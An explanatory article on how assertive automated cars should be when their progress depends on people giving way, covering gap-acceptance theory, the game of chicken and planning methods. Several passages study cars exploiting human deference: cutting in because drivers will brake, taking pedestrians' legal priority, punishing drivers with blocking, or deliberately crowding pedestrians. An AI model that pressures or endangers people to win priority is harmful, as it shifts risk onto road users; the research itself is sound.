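# How assertive AI agents should be when they rely on people giving way

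## Giving way on the road: rules, customs and gaps

When two road users want the same stretch of road at the same time, one has to let the other go first. Traffic law settles many of these encounters by giving one side the right of way. People settle the rest themselves, using local habit and what they can see of each other's speed and distance. An automated car's software predicts whether the people around the car will give way, and its designers must choose how far the car should act on that prediction. Any AI agent that shares space with people faces a version of this problem, but researchers have studied it most closely on the road.

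In countries that drive on the right, an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, so the oncoming cars have the right of way. An automated car making this turn can wait for a gap so large that no oncoming driver needs to change speed, which may take minutes in heavy traffic. Or it can start to turn into a smaller gap and count on the next oncoming driver to slow down. Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at the robotaxi company Waymo, called such turns "one of the trickiest things you can do in driving" in Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*.

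Waymo's cars have at times been too hesitant and at times too assertive. Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) reported complaints from people in Chandler, Arizona, that the company's vans hesitated too long at an unprotected left turn near its offices. Motor1's *Arizona Woman Tries Waymo For The First Time* describes a passenger's video in which the car crept into the near lane of oncoming traffic and stopped there, forcing several approaching drivers to brake, before it continued across the far lanes. These anecdotes don't show how often either problem occurs.

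A prediction about the other driver can also fail halfway through the turn. In 2022, the robotaxi company Cruise reported to the US road-safety regulator that one of its cars had braked hard in the middle of an unprotected left turn, in response to the path its software predicted for an oncoming vehicle. That vehicle was travelling well above the speed limit in a lane for buses and right turns. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, but this figure doesn't show how many of the other turns went smoothly because an oncoming driver slowed down.

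### Why people give way

Deference is giving way to another road user, whether or not a rule requires it. It looks much the same each time, with a car slowing or a person waiting, but the reasons differ.

Often a rule requires drivers to give way. For example, a driver at a stop sign on a side road waits for the traffic on the main road. Traffic engineers turn such rules into a ranking of movements. In *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, Troutbeck and Brilon describe four ranks. Rank 1 traffic has absolute priority, and all other traffic yields to every rank above its own. Traffic going straight along the main road has rank 1, a left turn off the main road has rank 2, and a left turn out of the side road at a four-way junction has rank 4. But drivers often violate the ranking, as Chu, Chaudhary and colleagues (2008) note in *Enhancements to PASSER V Signal Timing Optimization Program*.

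Custom can also lead drivers to give way where no rule requires it. In a slow queue of traffic, a driver will often leave room for one car to come out of a side street. The emerging driver has no priority but half expects the favour, and the driver who gave way does not expect to have to do it again at once. This is conventional deference, in which people give way because local custom leads both sides to expect it.

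People also sometimes give way because the other party has left them no safe alternative. The oncoming drivers in the Arizona video braked because a car was standing in their lane, even though they had the right of way and no custom required them to give it up.

The reason one driver gives way matters for predicting whether the next one will. A rule works only if the other driver knows it, has seen the car that has priority and is willing to obey. Customs vary between towns, and a visitor may not share them. Deference of the kind in the video depends only on the other driver's attention and brakes, so it can look perfectly reliable until the other driver is looking at a phone.

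Law and custom can also conflict. At many crosswalks the law gives pedestrians priority, but they still wait at the kerb until the cars have passed or a driver has clearly slowed for them. Drivers get used to this and keep their speed, which gives pedestrians good reason to keep waiting. The engineers' ranking is closer to the custom than to such a law. *Unsignalized Intersections*, an online guide to the standard American method, puts pedestrians who cross the main road in rank 2, below the through traffic. Because pedestrians are known to wait, an automated car that approaches the crosswalk at a steady speed will usually get through first, taking the priority that the law gives to them. This is exploitation in the sense that matters for the rest of the subject, and it requires no ill will. A program tuned to make good progress could end up doing it simply by predicting pedestrians accurately.

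### Gaps and the critical gap

Traffic engineers were measuring how drivers yield long before automated cars existed. They wanted to know how many vehicles an hour could pull out of a side road, and they developed a theory called gap acceptance to work it out. Most of the vocabulary for describing yielding still comes from that theory.

A gap is the time or distance between two vehicles into which a third road user may move. Drivers accept a gap by moving into it and reject it by letting it pass. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a conflict over shared space in which one side has the right of way and the other chooses whether to cross in front or wait. Engineers usually measure gaps in seconds from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, because this is easier to time from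 the roadside than the clear space between bumpers.

The critical gap is the smallest gap that a given driver would accept. Nobody can observe it directly, but the gaps a driver rejects and accepts can put bounds on it. If a driver lets gaps of 3 and 4 seconds go by and then takes one of 7 seconds, the critical gap lies between 4 seconds, the largest gap rejected, and 7 seconds, the gap accepted. A driver who takes the first gap provides no lower bound. Some drivers reject a gap and then accept a shorter one, which no fixed critical gap can explain. Analysts attribute this to inattention and adjust the record, as Troutbeck and Brilon describe.

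To get from these brackets to an estimate for a whole population, analysts commonly assume that critical gaps vary between drivers according to some distribution, often a log-normal one. Write *F* for its cumulative distribution function, aᵢ for the gap that driver *i* accepted and rᵢ for the largest gap that driver rejected. The probability that the driver's critical gap lies between the two is F(aᵢ) − F(rᵢ), and the likelihood of the whole sample is the product over all *n* drivers:

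$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(a_i)-F(r_i)\right]$$

The estimate is the distribution that makes *L* largest. Raff's method, which is older and simpler, finds the length at which the number of shorter gaps drivers accepted equals the number of longer gaps they rejected.

A third approach skips the individual driver and models the chance that a gap of a given length finds a taker. The American field study *Driver Behavior Study* did this for left turns off a main road, from video of 3,570 vehicles at 30 sites in Texas, Arizona and New York. It used the logistic function

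$$P(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}$$

where *x* is the gap in seconds and *P* the probability that a driver accepts it. The coefficient β₁ sets how steeply acceptance rises with the gap, and β₀ shifts the curve towards longer or shorter gaps. At one Texas junction with a 30 mph limit, the fitted values were β₀ = −4.22079 and β₁ = 0.840289. For a gap of 3 seconds the exponent term β₀ + β₁x comes to about −1.70, and P to about 15%. Acceptance reaches 50% where β₀ + β₁x is zero, at 4.22079 / 0.840289 = 5.02 seconds. It reaches 85% at 7.09 seconds. For a population, the 50% point usually serves as the critical gap.

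That point varied widely between sites, from 2.09 seconds at one Arizona junction to 6.59 at another. Some of the variation comes from poorly fitted curves. The curve for the 2.09-second site implies a 14% chance that a driver would accept a gap of zero seconds, and Raff's method gives a critical gap of 3.44 seconds for the same site.

Practising engineers usually look up a value in the US Highway Capacity Manual, the standard reference for calculating how much traffic a road can carry, rather than fitting their own curves. Bentley's *Two-way stop-controlled intersections*, a help page for traffic-modelling software, lists the base values from the manual's 2000 and 2010 editions.

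| Movement | Critical gap, two-lane main road | Critical gap, four-lane main road |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn off the main road | 4.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Right turn out of the side road | 6.2 s | 6.9 s |
| Straight across from the side road | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Left turn out of the side road | 7.1 s | 7.5 s |

A left turn out of a side road needs the longest gap because the driver must cross one stream of traffic and then get up to speed in another. Engineers add one second to the gap for a heavy vehicle where the main road has two lanes, and two seconds where it has four. Bentley warns users outside the United States that the numbers come from American traffic and may need changing.

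It would be a mistake to build 4.1 seconds into an automated car as the gap that people find safe. The critical gap shrinks as drivers wait. *Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time*, a field study that recommended the same base values, compared 15-minute periods at the same junctions and found smaller critical gaps when delays were longer. The manual's method also assumes that all drivers are identical and perfectly consistent. Troutbeck and Brilon call this assumption unrealistic but defend it because it changes the predicted flow by only a few percent. That error is acceptable when sizing a junction, but a car facing one particular driver can't rely on differences between drivers averaging out.

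### What an accepted gap leaves out

Gap data are good evidence about drivers without priority. Every rejected gap is an instance of a driver giving way, and the curve shows how drivers become less willing to give way as the gaps get longer. The data reveal very little about drivers with priority, because the theory normally assumes that drivers on the main road carry on as if nobody had pulled out. *Unsignalized Intersections* advises that the analyst has to modify the method where this assumption is false. It is false fairly often because, as Schumann and colleagues point out, a driver who accepts a gap may force the car with the right of way to slow down.

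Two turns can both be recorded as accepted gaps even if only one of them forces the oncoming driver to brake. In the *Driver Behavior Study*, a left turn across two lanes took 3.7 seconds on average. If an oncoming car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and is 75 metres away when such a turn begins, it is 5 seconds away, so the turning car clears with 1.3 seconds to spare even if the oncoming driver does nothing. If the oncoming car is only 45 metres away, or 3 seconds, the cars collide if its driver does nothing. If the driver takes one second to react, braking steadily at about 2.9 metres per second squared delays the car just long enough for the turning car to clear. This deceleration, which one vehicle's move forces on another, is called imposed braking.

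The record may even make the riskier one look safer than it was. *Driver Behavior Study* logged when each oncoming vehicle arrived and when each turning car set off and cleared each lane, but it does not list oncoming speed or braking among its measurements. If the observer timed the gap by when the oncoming car reached the junction, braking would lengthen the recorded gap, and the 3-second gap in the example would be recorded as 3.7 seconds. Anyone who used such records to judge which gaps are safe even when oncoming drivers don't brake would be relying on their braking without knowing it. The same ambiguity arises when people turn or cross in front of automated cars, except that the software does the braking.

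Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, criticizes models of this type more generally. Both drivers' actions determine who goes first, yet most driver models describe one person reacting to surroundings that do not react back. In Siebinga's experiment, pairs of people in linked simulators had to merge into one lane. Who went first depended mostly on their starting speeds and positions, and less on differences between the drivers. If that holds on real roads, a critical gap depends partly on the situation, and the same driver may seem bold at one junction and patient at another.

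### Assertiveness

Assertiveness is how readily an agent goes first when the outcome depends on the other side giving way. A car that turns left into a 12-second gap doesn't need anyone to give way, so how promptly it sets off is not a measure of its assertiveness. The 3-second turn in the example above was assertive because it was safe only if the oncoming driver braked. Game theorists study a simplified form of such encounters as the game of chicken, in which each side prefers to go first and the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way.

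Being assertive is different from breaking rules, though people often confuse the two. Futurism quotes a Waymo product director, Chris Ludwick, on the company's effort to make its cars "confidently assertive", and The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) puts several changes under that heading. Waymo's cars used to hang back when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver. A car that has the right of way there and now takes it promptly, trusting the other driver to wait, is more assertive but still within the law. The newspaper also reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. The turn broke a rule whether or not anyone else was near, but it was assertive only if somebody had to make room for it. Similarly, crossing a double yellow line to get round a parked delivery truck,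 which Futurism says Waymo's cars now do, may break a rule even when the opposite lane is empty, but it relies on another driver to give way only when a car is coming.

Speed is also separate from reliance on others giving way. A car doing 90 mph on an empty motorway relies on no one, while the Waymo in the Arizona video was barely moving when it made several drivers brake. But a wrong guess about whether someone will give way is more dangerous at higher speeds, because a faster oncoming car has less time to respond and needs more road to stop.

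## What game theory predicts when one side is known to give way

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a road version of the game of chicken, two drivers reach a junction at the same moment, and each can go or yield. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each driver, with driver A's number first.

| | B yields | B goes |
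|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither driver could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose A goes and B yields. A would drop from +1 to 0 by yielding instead, and B would drop from −1 to −100 by going, so neither has a reason to change. It is also an equilibrium for B to go and A to yield, for the same reason. Both equilibria are called pure because each driver does one thing with certainty.

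There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes with some probability. If B goes with probability *q*, A's average results are

$$U_{\text{go}}=(1-q)(1)+q(-100)=1-101q$$

$$U_{\text{yield}}=(1-q)(0)+q(-1)=-q$$

These are equal when 100*q* = 1, so A is indifferent between going and yielding only if B goes 1 time in 100. B faces the same payoffs, so A must also go 1 time in 100. The drivers then crash in 1 encounter out of 10,000. In 98% of encounters both yield, and the table doesn't show how long they then wait.

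If B is an automated car that everyone knows will always yield, *q* = 0. A then earns +1 by going and 0 by yielding, so A goes, as does every other driver who meets the car, and the car loses 1 each time. If the car instead has a 2% chance of not yielding, A averages −1.02 by going and −0.02 by yielding, so A does better to wait. The same is true for any chance above 1%, and if every driver responds by waiting, no collision happens.

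The figure of 1 in 100 comes from the loss of 100 in a crash. A player who would lose *C* instead should go only when the chance that the other side also goes is below 1/*C*. A player who would lose 10,000 should wait even if 999 cars in 1,000 would stop.

### How a convention picks the winner

The game has two pure equilibria, and the payoffs give drivers no way to choose between them. Drivers usually choose by something outside the payoffs, such as a rule that the vehicle on the right goes first. Each driver then does best by following the rule, because each expects the other to follow it. A driver who is on each side equally often never crashes and averages a payoff of 0, slightly better than the −0.01 of the mixed equilibrium. A rule that favoured the vehicle on the left would work just as well.

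Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people solve coordination problems by settling on whatever option stands out to both of them. David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969), defining a convention as, roughly, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when a different one could have served. Lewis was mainly concerned with cases in which people's interests largely coincide. Interests conflict more in Chicken. If the rule is that the driver on the left swerves, that driver would prefer the opposite rule but still can't gain by breaking this one alone.

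The biologist John Maynard Smith found the same logic in contests between animals. If a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, "the owner fights and the intruder retreats" can be a stable pattern even when owning a territory gives no advantage in the fight. The animals need only a difference that both can recognise.

In a town where pedestrians customarily wait for cars at crosswalks, that custom is an equilibrium. It can survive a law that gives pedestrians priority, because a pedestrian who relies on the law alone may step in front of a driver who expects them to wait. An automated car that follows the law there departs from this equilibrium, and people who expect it to follow the custom may misread what it does.

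### Why a visible commitment wins

A player can also win by showing that they can no longer yield. In Herman Kahn's illustration, one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver must then choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −100, and swerves. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) states the general result that a player who is bound to hold course, and makes this clear, will win against any rational opponent. This works only if the opponent sees the commitment in time and has not made the same one.

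People are bad at committing never to give way. A driver who has sworn not to brake will usually brake when a collision is seconds away, and other drivers know it. Software could make the commitment more believable because it follows a fixed rule even at the last second. The same rule can also run in every car in a fleet, so an encounter with one car is evidence about how all the others will behave.

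Car makers have most reason to commit to stopping. That commitment is easy to believe, but in the game of chicken, a player who is known to stop loses. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* reported that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, and concluded that such cars would have to avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists.

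A small threat is much harder to communicate. Suppose a company sets its cars to hold their course in 2% of encounters, which is enough to deter an informed driver in the example above. A driver who meets 100 of these cars still has a 13% chance of seeing every one of them stop. That driver could reasonably conclude that the cars always yield, start pushing in, and crash in 1 encounter out of 50. Software may be better than people at keeping a commitment, but nobody can check the rule by looking at the car, and the company can change it with a software update.

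### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to study what happens at crosswalks if automated cars always give way. In his model, pedestrians weigh the time they save by crossing now against the chance of injury. When the driver is human, that chance is small but real. As UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* explains, pedestrians know that drivers don't usually want to hit them, but any given driver may be distracted, drunk or a sociopath.

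Local custom affects who waits. Drivers are more likely to yield where traffic is heavy or tourists are unpredictable, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Crossing is riskier where pedestrians normally wait.

In Millard-Ball's model in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), automated cars change the pedestrian's calculation because they obey the rules and avoid collisions, and pedestrians know this. A pedestrian can step out and expect the car to stop, whatever the local custom. Millard-Ball adds that the car must have enough sight distance and room to brake. Cyclists gain the same advantage and can ride in the middle of the lane. So do other automated cars, which could cut in front of one another and expect the car behind to brake.

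If enough people behave this way, cars lose much of their speed advantage in dense districts. Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities might respond by pedestrianising their centres, or by putting up fences and fining people who cross illegally. Or travellers might keep driving themselves because a human driver still gets through faster. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, also worry that pedestrians and human drivers could dominate the road, and they simulate games between a pedestrian and a cautious car.

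The argument is valid, but it requires pedestrians to be very confident that the car will stop. With the payoffs above, suppose that 2 human drivers in 100 would fail to stop, but only 1 automated car in 1,000 would. Pedestrians should wait for the human drivers and cross in front of the automated cars, where their average payoff is about +0.9. But a penalty of 100 is far too low for being hit by a car. If injury is a million times worse than waiting, pedestrians should step out blindly only if fewer than 1 car in a million would fail to stop. In practice they can reduce the risk by stepping out early or watching for the car to slow down, so the model is more plausible for a slow street with good visibility than for a fast road.

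### Sequential chicken

Road users usually watch each other approach and adjust their speed as they go, rather than making one simultaneous choice. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game called sequential chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. The model divides the paths into squares, and on each turn both players simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down loses time, but arriving together is much worse for both players. They can't steer around each other, and they can signal only through their positions.

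The way to solve the game is to work backwards from the crossing point. Write *v*(*y*, *x*) for the two players' expected results when the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x*. Each turn is then a small game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions it leads to:

$$v(y,x)=\operatorname{value}\begin{bmatrix}v(y-1,x-1)&v(y-1,x-2)\\v(y-2,x-1)&v(y-2,x-2)\end{bmatrix}$$

The rows are the car's choices, with slow first and fast second, and the columns are the pedestrian's. "Value" means the results the players can expect at the equilibrium of that small game. The values of the final positions are known, so a computer can use them to calculate the values of earlier positions.

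If one player is clearly closer, that player goes first. When they are level and have equal costs, each slows down with some probability. Soni and Fox (2026) report in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that this probability rises towards one half as the players get closer. The tie ends when only one of them slows, and the other passes first. At a probability of one half, this happens on half of all turns, so a tie would survive ten such turns in only about 1 encounter in 1,000. The chance of a collision gets very small, but Fox and colleagues found that optimal play always includes some chance of one when position is the only signal.

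A car that always yields removes the risk of being hit, and with it the pedestrian's reason to slow down. On a busy street the car may never get through, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) reject as unethical the idea of programming cars to hit somebody occasionally. That would be the solution if a crash were the car's only threat, but they point out that the equations also work with a milder penalty imposed more often. They mention horns and jets of water, but they mainly propose that the car come uncomfortably close. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the edge of personal space at about 1.2 metres, and a car can enter that space while it can still stop.

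The one-shot game gives a rough estimate of how often the car must carry out a threat to deter pedestrians. If a pedestrian minds a crash 100 times as much as waiting, the car has to hold its course in just over 1 encounter in 100. If the threat is a close approach and the pedestrian minds that only four times as much as waiting, the car has to carry it out in more than 1 encounter in 4. A penalty no worse than waiting would deter nobody, however often the car imposed it. The milder threat is therefore safer for each person who ignores it, but the car would have to make many more people uncomfortable.

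Soni and Fox tested the model on a small, real one-seat vehicle, with 27 people who each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, it travelled at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and people had to walk in tiny steps. They yielded more often as they got closer, much as the model predicts, although within the last metre they yielded almost every time rather than half the time. The model fit best when it treated a conflict as no worse for the pedestrian than losing 3 seconds. Because that is far too low a value for being run over, Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding discomfort, or that they trusted the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle. Three people said they had deliberately pushed ahead to test the operator.

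Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations. This is weak evidence about who would go first on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further back after each loss. The estimated delay people would accept to avoid a crash also depends heavily on the setting. Camara and Fox report a similar value, about 3 seconds, for pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people behaved as if avoiding a collision were worth almost any delay.

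### Cut-ins and the long-run mix

Drivers can exploit a cautious car too. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models a human driver considering a cut-in as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and predicts how the other will respond. The driver predicts that an automated car behind will brake, and assigns no penalty to the conflict, but assumes that a human-driven car will keep its speed. The driver therefore accepts a smaller gap in front of an automated car. Song calls the range between the smallest gaps the driver would accept in the two cases the "exploitation window".

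The size of this window determines how often exploitation is possible. Song assumes that gaps follow an exponential distribution, so that if the average gap is 1/λ, the share of gaps inside the window is

$$P=e^{-\lambda g_A}-e^{-\lambda g_H}$$

where *g*_A and *g*_H are the critical gaps in front of automated and human-driven cars. Suppose the average gap is 40 metres and a driver would take 10 metres in front of an automated car but only 25 metres or more in front of a human. About 24% of gaps then fall in the window.

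Each of these cut-ins makes the car behind brake, and the braking spreads back through the traffic. Song finds that the disruption is worst when about 45% of cars are automated, close to the half-and-half mix where human drivers and automated cars meet most often. The result comes from theory and simulation, and it rests on the strong assumptions that drivers know for certain that automated cars will yield and expect human drivers not to. Real drivers do brake for people who cut in, so the true window may be much smaller.

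*How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Bitar, Watling and Romano, 2022) considers a longer period, using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Types of vehicle spread through sales, and styles of driving spread through imitation. Each vehicle can either facilitate (cooperate over priority) or escalate (try to take priority). The payoffs below include the effort of the encounter and list the human driver's result first.

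| | Automated car facilitates | Automated car escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver facilitates | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.4, 0.45 |
| Human driver escalates | 0.35, −0.2 | −0.35, −0.65 |

The human driver does better by escalating whatever the car does, and the car's best reply is to facilitate. While automated cars are rare, they meet almost only human drivers, and their payoff averages −0.2. Human drivers mostly meet one another and average −0.15, so the automated cars do worse and fail to spread.

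When automated cars can communicate, they always cooperate with one another, and each earns 0.3 instead of 0.05 from such an encounter. This helps once there are many of them, but human drivers still earn 0.05 more than automated cars, whatever the share of each. Bitar and colleagues then add a subsidy that is largest when automated cars are rare and stops when they make up half of all vehicles. With the subsidy, automated cars spread until they reach about half, and their share stays there.

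The payoffs are illustrative, and the prediction that human drivers will exploit automated cars depends on one of them. When both sides escalate, the model gives the human driver 80% of the priority and the automated car 20%. If the split were even, the human driver's payoff from mutual escalation would fall from −0.35 to −0.65, below the −0.4 from giving way. The game would then be chicken again, with no built-in winner. The model can be used to work out how persistent exploitation would affect the spread of automated cars, but not whether people will exploit them.

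### Whether people fit the models

People can treat automated cars differently only if they can tell which cars are automated. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes field experiments in which people following an automated car drove differently only when they could see that it was automated. This suggests that people would treat an unmarked automated car roughly as they treat a human driver, although following a car isn't the same as competing with it for priority.

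People need to know what an automated car will do, not just that it is automated. The Register (2016) reports Millard-Ball's view that pedestrians either already know that automated cars will defer to them or will find out by encountering them. That is plausible for a fleet that behaves the same way for years, but less so where several companies run different software or one company changes its own. Someone who learned to step in front of Waymo's cars when they were more hesitant might now be relying on outdated knowledge.

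The models also leave out most of what people care about. The simplest version includes only time and injury, so it doesn't predict that a driver will give up time to let a car out of a side street. Pedestrians may wait because they think pushing in is rude or because they don't want a fine. If a car always yields, crossing is worth +1 and waiting is worth 0, so pedestrians will still wait if crossing brings an expected fine or a feeling of shame that outweighs the 1 they would gain.

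*Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* compared four game-theoretic models with the behaviour of 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators, and the pairs didn't behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts. This is direct evidence against assuming that people play equilibrium strategies, and a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a car's probability of yielding from a payoff table. It weakens Millard-Ball's argument less, since pedestrians can notice that a car stops every time without computing an equilibrium.

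In many encounters there may be little to negotiate. In *A heuristic model for pedestrian intention estimation*, Camara, Merat and Fox (2019) tried to predict who would go first in 55 recorded encounters between pedestrians and a car, mainly by comparing how far each was from the crossing point. Their rule was right in 53 of them by the time the pedestrian reached the kerb, but by then a pedestrian has often already begun to stop. The rule also needed a scaling factor in the car's favour, and without it was right in only 42. They conclude that game theory is needed mainly for near-ties. Near-ties may be a small share of all encounters, but a car's assertiveness matters most in them.

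### When the person has more to lose

So far the machine has been the side that gives way, but unequal stakes can reverse this. Suppose a pedestrian would lose 1,000 in a crash and the company that runs the car would lose only 10. The pedestrian should go only if the chance that the car also goes is below 1 in 1,000. The company gains from going as long as fewer than 1 in 10 pedestrians also go. If neither is sure what the other will do, the pedestrian has much more reason to back down.

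In the mixed equilibrium, the more vulnerable side is, counterintuitively, bolder. The car goes 1 time in 1,000 and the pedestrian 1 time in 10. This is because each side's probability of going has to keep the other side indifferent between going and yielding, so it depends on how bad a crash would be for the other side. Sequential chicken is supposed to give the more intuitive result, but descriptions of that result differ. Camara and Fox write that the weaker side yields more often, while Soni and Fox write that the stronger side yields less often and the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same. Neither description matches the one-shot mixed equilibrium, so the intuitive result must depend on the sequence of moves or the model's rule for selecting an equilibrium, and not on unequal stakes alone.

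A machine gains a more dependable advantage when it can commit to a strategy. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which a human driver and an automated car meet at a one-lane bridge. Each player's reward starts at 13 cents and falls by a cent for every two seconds the player takes to cross. If the car can commit to a strategy and the human responds as well as possible, the car earns most by exploiting the human, always crossing first even when the human arrived first and has the right of way.

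Cooper and colleagues didn't want a car that behaves like this, so they gave it a conditional strategy. The car follows the right of way until the human forces it back, and then punishes the human in the next round. To choose the punishment, the program solves

$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_A,M(\pi_A))\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_B(\pi_A,M(\pi_A))\le\theta$$

Here π_A is the car's strategy, *M*(π_A) is the human's best response to it, and *V*_A and *V*_B are the expected rewards of the car and the human. The cap θ limits how much the human can earn. With a cap of 2 cents, the car blocks the bridge for 18 seconds before it finishes crossing. This strategy relies on repeated encounters to discourage exploitation without threatening a crash, but on a real street the car would have to recognise a driver it had met before.

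How much a company profits from exploiting pedestrians depends on who bears the losses when one of them fails to yield. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 50 doesn't notice the car. In the example above, a company that bears only its own collision loss of 10 averages +0.78 by always going and −0.02 by always yielding, so it would choose to go, even though this causes a collision in 1 of every 50 encounters on average. If it must also bear the pedestrian's loss of 1,000, going averages about −19 and yielding is clearly better.

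## How driving systems learn when people will give way

In the games above, a car can calculate whether to go if it is given how often the other side yields. A real driving system has to estimate this, usually for one driver over the next few seconds. The estimate can come from recordings of traffic, from a model of what drivers want, from watching how a driver behaves, or from practice in simulation. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, relies on this estimate when deciding whether to go first.

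### Predicting from recorded traffic

Most systems start from recordings. The training part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, shows how cars, cyclists and pedestrians moved in about 500,000 scenes of 9 seconds each. Engineers show a neural network the start of a scene and adjust the network until its predictions match what happened next. They don't have to label who yielded, because if drivers in the recordings usually slow down when another car edges into their lane, the network has to learn this to predict their speeds well.

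Early planners typically predicted where each road user would go, treated those paths as fixed and looked for a way around them. As *M2I* (2022) points out, a network that predicts each driver separately has trouble with cases like a left-turning driver who slows down to avoid another car. Fixed predictions also make the planner too cautious, because the car waits if the predicted traffic leaves no opening, even when a driver would have slowed down for it.

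In 2021, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo published *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*. Their network takes a proposed path for the automated car as an extra input and predicts what other drivers will do given that path. The planner can use these predictions to compare moving in now with waiting. But the recordings contain only the path each car took, so they can't show what other drivers would have done if that car had taken a different one.

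Engineers can also skip the separate prediction and train a network to copy what a human driver did in each situation. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\left(\pi_\theta(s_i),a_i\right)$$

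Here *s*ᵢ is a recorded situation, *a*ᵢ is what the driver did in it, π_θ(*s*ᵢ) is what the network would do, and ℓ measures the difference. A cloned driver moves into gaps of the same size as the human drivers did. It relies about as much as those drivers did on other people giving way, without calculating how likely they are to do so.

### Planning against a driver's best response

The influential method in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models a human driver as someone who tries to maximise a reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the lane. The researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and looked for the weights that made their driving most likely, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning.

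The planner then considers many possible plans for the car. For each plan it calculates the driver's best response, and it chooses the plan with the best result for the car once the driver has responded:

$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\left(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\right)$$

*R*_H and *R*_R are the human's and the car's rewards, *x*₀ is the starting situation, and *u*_H and *u*_R are their sequences of steering and acceleration. This is a Stackelberg game like the one Song used for cut-ins, except that here the automated car leads and the human follows.

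Suppose the car wants to change lanes and a driver is slightly behind it in the next lane. If the car moves in, the driver can brake, with a penalty of 2, or carry on and crash, with a penalty of 100. The driver's best response is to brake, so the planner predicts that moving in, the quickest option, is safe. A planner that treated the driver as a moving obstacle would predict a crash from the same move and merge behind instead.

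The car pushed in, without being programmed to, because the driver's braking saved it time and had no downside for the car. The same calculation led it to block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and to back up slightly at a junction so that a driver would go first. In a user study, people's responses suggested that the car could influence them as intended.

In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. But if the driver in the next lane has the right of way, cutting in because that driver is known to brake is exploitation. Designers can discourage this by adding a penalty for inconveniencing the driver to the car's reward, as some later methods do.

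### Estimating how selfish a driver is

With a single set of weights, the planner expects every driver in the same situation to respond in the same way. Real drivers differ, and in 2019 Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology to describe how. Social value orientation is how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward compared with their own. They express it as an angle φ:

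$$g_1=\cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2$$

where *r*₁ is the driver's own reward, *r*₂ is the other driver's and *g*₁ is what the driver tries to maximise. At 0° the driver is egoistic and cares only about *r*₁. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weights both equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and cares only about *r*₂. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other driver's loss.

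The angle determines which favours a driver will do. If an oncoming driver loses 2 seconds by slowing down and saves a turning car 10, the driver gains from yielding when 10 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ. This is true when tan φ is above 0.2, which means an angle above about 11°. If yielding saves the turning car only 2 seconds, the angle must be above 45°.

A car has to infer other drivers' angles from how they move. Its program predicts how a driver with each of many possible angles would move, compares these predictions with the driver's actual movement, and gives more weight to the angles that fit. It repeats this throughout the encounter.

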